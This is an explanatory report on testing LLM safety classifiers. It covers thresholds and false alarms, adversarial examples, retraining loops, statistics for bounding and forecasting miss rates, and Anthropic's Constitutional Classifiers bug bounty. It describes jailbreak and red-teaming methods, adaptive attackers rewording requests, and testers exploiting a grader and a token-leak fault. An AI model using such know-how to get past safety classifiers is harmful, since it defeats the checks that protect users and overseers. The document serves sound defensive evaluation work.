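# Automated adversarial testing of LLM safety classifiers at the pace of deployment

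## What a safety classifier does and how it is tested

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless, so that a system can block the text, reroute it or hold it for review. "Harmful" means whatever the operator's written policy lists, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Forums have long run such classifiers on their users' comments. Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now run them on users' messages and the model's replies.

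Most developers also train their language models to refuse harmful requests. The classifier and this refusal training can fail independently, and a test of one is a poor test of the other. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, point out that widely cited test sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench measure whether an attack succeeds against a language model. People sometimes run the same prompts through a classifier and report its accuracy. But attackers typically tuned those prompts against one particular language model, so the score partly reflects that model's weaknesses.

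### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, and can catch a harmful one even if the user phrased the request innocently. Each checks only half of the conversation, so both can miss harm that is sometimes apparent only when the message and answer are read together. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

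An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to pair an input classifier with an output-only one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the company's testers found attacks that got past the pair, and that the company then replaced it with an exchange classifier. The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then repeatedly scores the growing answer together with the prompt. The first version used about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model had to read the outputs.

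Timing also matters, because chatbots show their answers while still producing them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches in *SentGuard*. A response-level classifier waits for the complete answer, by which time the user may have read it. A token-level classifier runs after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it has to judge fragments. Their system checks each finished sentence while the language model writes the next one.

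Frequent checking gives a classifier more chances to flag something legitimate. Yu and colleagues counted a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the classifier flagged it at any point. By that measure, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 5% of the safe answers in one public test set and 45% in the team's own set, which includes the model's long written-out reasoning. The 45% figure calls for some caution because the team built that set to showcase sentence-level checking, and the version of Qwen3Guard they tested is designed for complete answers. Still, if a classifier checks partial answers in production, testing it on whole answers doesn't measure how it performs there.

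### From score to decision

Most classifiers yield a number between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated probability that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on any text whose score reaches it:

flag the text if p(harmful | text) ≥ threshold; otherwise let it pass.

A classifier makes a miss (a false negative) when it lets harmful text through, and a false alarm (a false positive) when it flags legitimate text. Lowering the threshold on the same classifier can reduce misses only by flagging more text, some of which will be legitimate. The invented counts below show results for 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, at three threshold settings of the same classifier.

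| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 693 | 12% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful messages but adds 89 false alarms, between four and five for each extra message caught. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches another 15 but adds 594 false alarms, or about 40 for each. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. An operator worried about weapons instructions might accept it, but one screening for rude language almost certainly would not.

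Developers make this trade in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues first decided how many refusals they could tolerate, then set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They later put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. The first classifier's threshold can be very low because a flag only sends the conversation to the second, which receives about 10% of traffic. Operators of Qwen3Guard can in effect lower its threshold by running it in strict mode, which counts the middle label, "Controversial", as harmful.

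A detection rate is nearly useless without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flags everything catches every attack. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. But the test set deliberately excluded borderline content, where lowering the threshold for flagging causes more false alarms, so the result doesn't show that the classifier avoids the trade-off between the two rates. The team also rewrote harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards). In that test, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 95.3% of the real attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

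### What counts as an adversarial example

Those benchmarks are fixed lists. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail so that someone can fix the failure. A red team testing a safety classifier looks for adversarial examples, which are texts that are harmful under the written policy but that the classifier passes as harmless.

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, put the idea in symbols. Take a starting text x whose true label is y, and a new text u derived from it. Then u is adversarial for a classifier f if

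true label of u = y, and f(u) ≠ y.

When y = harmful, the first condition requires that u is still harmful, and the second requires that the classifier labels it harmless. A program can check the second condition by querying the classifier, but the first is much harder to check.

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where the first condition is usually met without extra effort. An attacker changes pixel values so slightly that a person sees the same picture, so an altered photo of a cat still shows a cat. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that text has no clear equivalent, because a reader can always tell two different strings of words apart. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning. If "hurt" is replaced with "meet" in "I will hurt you tomorrow", the classifier correctly stops flagging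 the sentence, but a program that checks only the classifier's verdict would record a successful attack.

Errors of this kind inflated the results of much of the early work. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two well-known word-swapping methods preserved the meaning of the original. The methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the team's minimum of 4. After the team tightened one method's rules on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

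*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger check, with 378 participants and nine methods of altering text. Participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so ordinary disagreement explains some of the changed labels, and the alterations explain the remaining 17 percentage points or so. For two of the nine methods, participants chose the original label only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

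Both studies used film and service reviews labelled positive or negative, and harm is probably harder to judge than sentiment. In the hate-speech experiments of *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), a word-swapping program replaced the name of an ethnic group with a slur, as though the two were synonyms. In *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors, annotators checked a sample of altered texts for whether each was still hateful and whether it still targeted the same group.

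Morris and colleagues list further requirements that an attack may have to meet, such as correct grammar, few changed characters and an unsuspicious look. Dyrmishi and colleagues insist that an attack look unsuspicious, because hate speech or a phishing email has to work on a human reader. That seems right for a forum. A chatbot's reader is a language model, which may well answer a clumsy or misspelled request, so a tester there has less reason to throw out awkward text. A person can also write an adversarial example from scratch instead of altering an existing text, and then there is no original from which to copy the label.

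So someone or something has to judge every candidate against the policy, and people do not always agree in their judgments. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, measured agreement among trained annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.815 when the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses, and fell to 0.55 and then 0.52 once they modelled their entries on real hate sites.

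### The loop: find, label, retrain, test again

Finding a miss is useful because the classifier can learn from it. Dinan and colleagues borrowed the procedure from contests in secure programming and turned it into a cycle for text classifiers:

1. Build a classifier. Theirs started from BERT, an early language model, and learned from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.
2. Break it. Paid online workers wrote messages that they considered offensive and that the classifier marked as safe. They had two tries for each point and could earn five points.
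3. Fix it. The team trained a new classifier on the 1,000 messages from that round together with all the earlier data.
4. Repeat, with the new classifier as the target.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Profanity almost disappeared from their messages, and by the third round nearly 10% contained the word "not", compared with fewer than 3% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat.

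To test whether the adversarial part mattered, the team trained a second series of classifiers on the same number of those ordinary offensive messages. On the adversarial test messages, this series reached an F1 score of 41.8, while the classifier from the loop reached 67.6. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. On the original Wikipedia comments, the retrained classifier caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 85% to 71%. Retraining therefore lowered the miss rate partly by trading misses for false alarms, much as a lower threshold would have.

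Vidgen and colleagues ran the same cycle for hate speech with more care over the labels. Dinan's workers decided for themselves what was offensive, whereas Vidgen's team employed 20 trained annotators, had others check their entries and sent disputed ones to experts, who threw out 385 in the first round. From the second round on, half of the new entries were minimal edits that flipped the label, for example from hateful to harmless, so that keywords alone would not be enough to classify them. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries. The share that the current classifier got wrong fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

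The last step may be flat because the classifier stopped improving, or because it improved about as fast as the annotators did. Vidgen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Threats fooled the classifiers 18% of the time and veiled hostility 46%, and annotators also tend to disagree most about veiled hostility. So as a loop progresses, the easy misses run out and the loop relies more on whoever judges the entries.

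### The classifiers in use in 2026

Dinan's and Vidgen's classifiers were small models that gave a text one of two labels. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model further trained to label both user messages and model answers. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, single out its list of harms, which an operator can change without retraining the model from scratch. Classifiers built on language models have since become the dominant kind, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). Their training sets have also grown, from about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, according to the inventory in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark.

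The table draws on that inventory, on the model descriptions in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) and on Waibl and colleagues. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Classifier | Developer | Access | Size | Distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Open | 12 | Latest of four versions since 2023 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Open | 2, 9, 27 | Four harm categories |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Open | 7 | Also detects whether the model refused |
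| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Open | 0.6, 4, 8 | "Controversial" label; separate streaming version |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Open | 8 | Accepts the operator's own risk categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Open | 20 | Accepts own categories and explains its verdicts |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | Commercial service | Undisclosed | Screens for attacks as well as harmful content |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | In-house | Undisclosed | Guard Anthropic's own models |

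Some operators skip the specialised classifier and ask a general model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a text is harmful. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the best systems of each kind in detecting plain harmful content, and the specialised ones typically ran about five times faster. The median specialised system wrongly flagged half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the median general model.

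All of these systems change often. Developers replace the classifier or the language model behind it, and operators add languages and rewrite their policies. If the classifier uses an adjustable list of harms, a rewritten policy can change what it flags the same day, and earlier test results then no longer describe the current system. Dinan and colleagues found that a single change can undo earlier gains. Their classifier was hardest to fool after the third round, but when they moved it from single messages to conversations, the average score of the workers trying to fool it rose from 1.6 back up to 2.89.

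Vidgen's 20 annotators needed four months for their four rounds. Lal and colleagues conclude that programs will have to write the adversarial examples, because companies now deploy language models so quickly and at such scale. Someone must still judge the candidate examples, retrain the classifier and test it again. Can this whole loop run as fast as the deployment changes?

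## Estimate how much testing a deployment calls for

The amount of testing a classifier needs depends on how many messages it screens, how many kinds of message those are, and how often the system around it changes. Volume determines how rare misses must be before an operator can live with them. Variety determines how many separate miss rates someone has to measure, because a low rate for threats in English is weak evidence about fraud in Turkish. Change determines how soon the results go out of date. As a first approximation,

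tests per year = tests per kind of message × kinds of message × changes per year.

### Volume, variety and change

Companies publish counts of users more often than counts of messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from just over 900 million in February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini app had reached one billion users by October, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts users per week and its competitors count them per month, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

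*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives message volume only as "billions" of queries a day. Google reports how many tokens developers send through its APIs, which was 32 billion a minute in October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). In July it was 22 billion, up from 16 billion the quarter before, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*, so the traffic doubled in about half a year.

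At a given miss rate, a classifier misses more harmful messages as traffic grows. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1.2 billion messages a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% would let through 120 of the 120,000 harmful messages each day. On a service a hundredth of that size, with the same share of harmful messages, it would let through about one a day.

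The variety of inputs to test grows quickly because languages, harm categories, products and forms of input combine. OpenAI's researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour while preparing to release a single model (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). In AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, one query in five involves voice, images or documents, and queries run about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A test set of short typed sentences covers little of this variety. Miss rates also differ a lot between categories, as they did between threats and veiled hostility in Vidgen's experiment.

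Developers release new models often. Google said in July 2026 that it planned to ship new models every month, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026). On 28 October it launched Gemini 4 Carbon, initially for a small group of cybersecurity specialists. Its previous frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, had come out two weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in late September. In August it had made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans and lifted the limits on text messages for free accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The August update therefore changed the model and very likely increased the volume of messages.

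A new language model directly changes the answers that an output or exchange classifier receives. An input classifier still receives messages from the same users, although they may start asking for different things. Usage also changes between releases. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that deployment and the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

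### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tester draws n harmful texts at random from those a classifier will meet, and the classifier catches every one. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the classifier catches each text with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

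(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 tests without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. This means that a classifier with a higher miss rate would miss at least once in 3,000 tests at least 95% of the time.

If the classifier does miss something, the same reasoning gives a higher bound:

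| Misses in 3,000 tests | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The size of a deployment affects which miss rate is worth proving. It isn't part of the formula, so 3,000 clean tests prove the same upper limit on the miss rate whether a classifier screens a million messages or a billion. In the invented service above, an operator who wants to average less than one miss a day needs a miss rate below 1 in 120,000, which takes 360,000 clean tests. A service a hundredth of the size needs only 3,600 to meet the same daily target.

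A classifier also has to be considerably better than the bound to pass reliably. One that misses exactly 1 in 120,000 has a 95% chance of failing at least one of those 360,000 tests, and even one with a tenth of that miss rate has a 26% chance.

Measuring a low failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. About 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of that size with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million tests, which is roughly the rate divided by the square of the standard error.

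The rule of three also requires random, independent tests. Three thousand rewordings of ten prompts count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because a classifier that catches one wording is likely to catch many of the others. Prompts that a red team picked because they looked likely to work aren't a random sample, so the rule doesn't apply to them either. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that automated red teaming finds severe failures by shifting its tests towards prompts that cause them. The results therefore show where and how a model fails, but don't give the probability of failure in any independently chosen population of prompts.

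### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical deployment that covers 20 languages and 10 harm categories has 200 combinations of language and category. With 3,000 tests for each combination, the operator needs 600,000 tests. If a person spends two minutes writing and checking each test, the work takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one full-time tester.

All that work establishes only an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate in each combination. If a combination receives 10,000 harmful messages a day, the classifier could still miss nearly ten of them.

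Pooling the results can hide a weak combination of language and category. A total of 600,000 tests with no misses puts the average miss rate below 1 in 200,000, but one combination could still have a miss rate of 0.1% while the others have zero. Attackers who find that combination would face its miss rate rather than the average.

Testing 200 combinations also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If every combination had a true miss rate of exactly 0.1%, about ten of them would still get through 3,000 tests without a miss. To be 95% confident about all 200 at once, the operator has to cut each combination's chance of passing by luck from 5% to 0.025%, which takes about 8,300 tests per combination, or 1.66 million in total.

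Google plans monthly releases. Repeating even the original 600,000 tests for each release would take 7.2 million tests and 240,000 hours a year. Testing three products separately would triple that.

An operator can reduce these figures by accepting looser bounds where the stakes are lower. Instructions for making weapons warrant a much tighter bound than rude language does, and some combinations will have almost no traffic. Still, at two minutes a test, counting passes and failures soon takes too long, and the alternative is to learn more from each test.

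### Forecasting failures from a small test set

A pass-or-fail count throws away the near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their work, done mostly at Anthropic, concerns language models rather than classifiers. It goes as follows:

1. Measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a given unwanted output when the model is sampled. A model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A single attempt would almost certainly record a pass, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%.
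2. Rank the test queries by elicitation probability and look at the top. The level that only one query in 1,000 reaches is the top 1/1,000 quantile. It is roughly what to expect from the worst query in a batch of 1,000.
3. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but spreads out the small probabilities, which would otherwise bunch together near zero.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line.
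5. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three families of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel family, in which the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. If S is the share of queries scoring at least ψ, then

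ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The invented figures below show the extrapolation. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The first two rows therefore come from the test, and the last two come from the extended line.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
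|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In this example, the worst query the tester has seen works about once in 90 attempts. The forecast is that a deployment a hundred times larger will include a query that works about once in five attempts.

Jones and colleagues derive two more quantities from the line. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted output when each query runs once:

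1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if every individual query looks safe. If each of ten thousand queries has a 0.01% chance of eliciting an unwanted output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team used a language model without refusal training to write 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then repeatedly split the queries into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, so they could compare each forecast with what actually happened.

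When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion rarely changes a decision.

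Underestimates matter most for safety. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query's elicitation probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk. But an operator who relied on it would still be falsely reassured in about one case in three.

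The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency. With test sets of 1,000 queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel method and 4.04 for the simpler method, which can evidently badly misestimate rare queries because it extrapolates from typical ones.

In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts still worked with this method, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

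Developers can also use the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. The team compared a cheap model with a more expensive one that could write fewer attack queries for the same money, and used small samples to forecast which would find the worst query. The forecast was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

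The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different forecast. A small test set may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply, and errors shrank as test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but this is a conjecture, since the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test.

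### Estimating tail risk more cheaply

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues took 313 plainly harmful requests and gave each one to five small open models. When they took only the most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

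They used importance sampling to estimate the model's elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and sampled from this altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it, and the weighted average gave the estimate for the original model. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't use it.

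Kim and colleagues also concentrate their samples where failures are common, but they search among inputs rather than outputs. They wrote templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily, and in one template 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. A program that learned to sample failure-prone inputs more often, and corrected for doing so, matched the precision of ordinary random sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs, though only 4 to 16 times fewer for another model and template. The program needs some failures to learn from, and the team left out cases where it found too few.

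A method that grades severity can start before it has found any failures. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produced the most severe behaviour, generate variations on those without letting the severity drop, and repeat. Suppose each round keeps the worst 10%. If 20% of the prompts reach the target severity after two rounds, the estimated probability of that severity is

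0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

The team estimated probabilities this way with as few as 200 queries to a model and without access to its internals. But they measured overlong and repetitive answers, not harmful ones. They also used a mathematical procedure that picks tokens at random to generate their prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

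Replaying real traffic gives the closest estimates of real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model then counted the misbehaviour. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, and 92% of the time for disallowed content, such as sexual material. For the same content, predictions from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct 54% of the time. Outside auditors rarely have a company's logs, but predictions from replaying the public WildChat conversations were off by a factor of only 2.44 on average.

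The largest error for the newest model was 21-fold, mainly because the simulated setting differed from the real one. Replay is also unlikely to catch the rarest failures. The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the rate given by the rule of three for 100,000 conversations with no failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

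### What changes when the target is a classifier

All of this work tested language models, and a classifier differs in several ways that affect the forecast.

An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its chance of missing a particular text is either 0 or 1, and repeated sampling adds no information. The score is the natural replacement for the elicitation probability. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful text that scores 0.51 came much closer to being missed than one that scores 0.99.

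Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 catches all 1,000 harmful texts in a test. By the rule of three, its miss rate is below 0.3%. Now suppose the ten lowest scores run from 0.95 down to 0.88. The tester converts scores to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), to spread out the values near 1, and these ten run from about 3 down to 2. If the log-odds of the lowest score keep falling by about 1 with each tenfold increase in harmful texts, the lowest score will be about 0.73 among 10,000 texts and about 0.5 among 100,000. The forecast is about one miss in 100,000, some 300 times lower than the rule-of-three bound, but the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that this trend continues.

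Jones and colleagues did not test that assumption for classifier scores. An operator can check it by fitting the line to 1,000 labelled texts and seeing how well the line predicts the lowest scores among the next 10,000. If it predicts them well, one fit gives a miss rate for every threshold the operator might choose. Retraining the classifier changes its scores, so the operator then needs a new fit.

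With an output or exchange classifier, the text to be scored varies even when the query is fixed, because the model writes a new answer each time. Elicitation probability then applies almost unchanged, as the chance that a fixed query produces a harmful answer that the classifier passes. This figure depends on both the classifier and the language model, so a low one may only mean that the model refuses well, which could change with the next release. To test the classifier itself, the operator needs to feed it harmful answers, whether or not the current model would write them.

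Correct labels also matter more, because the line depends on the ten lowest-scoring texts labelled harmful, and a harmless text mislabelled as harmful is likely to be among them. A few such mistakes could ruin the forecast, but a second judge can check all ten texts in a few minutes.

Replaying traffic through a new classifier is easy, but it measures false alarms better than misses. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random million contains about 100 harmful ones. Someone would have to find those among all the messages the classifier passed, and even then, 100 texts could at best show that the miss rate is below 3%. Most of the harmful test texts will have to come from another source, which is one reason to use a generator.

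### Why determined attackers do better than the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. This seems a reasonable approximation for ordinary users. Williams and colleagues separated the causes of their errors and found that using conversations from an earlier model's users accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error.

The assumption fails for someone trying to get past the classifier. The simulated misusers in the forecasting experiments were non-adaptive, meaning each query was drawn independently of the others. A real attacker can try again after a failure. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets a certain harmful request past a classifier. A user who asks once succeeds 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can see which attempts failed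 and adjust will usually need fewer attempts.

Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant as an attack. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without telling it to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Those figures are for language models, and classifiers may be less sensitive to wording. But random tests measure the effect of typical wording, so they can understate the risk from an attacker who uses the best wording found so far.

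The team also used some of the paraphrases to forecast the worst result among the rest, and the forecast was close. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of the same requests in both groups. An attacker may make a kind of request that the test set doesn't contain in any wording.

Attackers can also change the traffic by resending a wording that gets past the classifier or sharing it with others. A text that made up one in a million harmful messages during testing may make up a large share of them a week later, and the classifier will miss every copy. The rule of three and the Gumbel line cannot account for this because both depend on how common each kind of text was when the tester drew the sample.

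The first round of Dinan's experiment gives some idea of the gap. Ordinary online workers won nearly all the available points, although the classifier caught most of the offensive comments in its original test set. The Gumbel method tends to overestimate, but the researchers measured that tendency with queries from an unchanged source, so it is not a safety margin against this kind of search.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, which would help as usage changes. An operator can also fit the line to queries from an automated attacker, much as the team did when it compared two models as sources of attacks. The result predicts what more queries from that attacker would achieve, but a different attacker may do better.

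Jones and colleagues point out that a direct search for failures can turn up ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by covering the wrong inputs. A deployment therefore needs both a random sample, to measure how the classifier handles ordinary traffic, and an adversarial search. The rule of three gives the size of the random sample. No comparable formula exists for the search, because the result depends on the searcher's skill and persistence. A sensible minimum is the effort the operator expects a real attacker to make.

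## Work out what human testers can cover

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to look for ways past its Constitutional Classifiers, and has published how many people took part, how long they spent and what they found. The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) concentrates on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs a method that works at nearly every step. In every exercise, the testers attacked the classifiers together with the language model behind them.

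### The 2025 bug bounty and public demonstration

The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The exercise lasted two months, according to Anthropic's announcement. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They used logs to count the time slots in which each person sent a query, and chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. People may overstate their own hours, so the total could be too high.

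A language model graded the answers against a list of key facts that a model without safeguards usually gives. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. Testers submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were relevant and not superseded. None passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

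Even the nine best reports were less serious than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that the top-scoring ones mostly exploited the grader, earning points for answers that would have been little use to an attacker. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so testers were attacking a system too strict to deploy.

Anthropic's accounts disagree about whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. One report seemed to contain one, but the team traced it to a software fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The 2025 paper therefore reports no universal jailbreaks, while Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports one, which may be the same case counted differently. The fault was outside the classifier, but the harmful text still reached the user, so testers need to attack the deployed system as well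 as the classifier alone.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, arguing that a strategy that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His objection matters more for most other classifiers. A forum that screens for threats, for example, has no equivalent of the many-step weapons project, and every threat that gets through is a miss.

To separate the classifiers' contribution from the model's, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the testers' queries on different set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rate without safeguards was low because testers had often reworded a question until it no longer asked for the harmful information.

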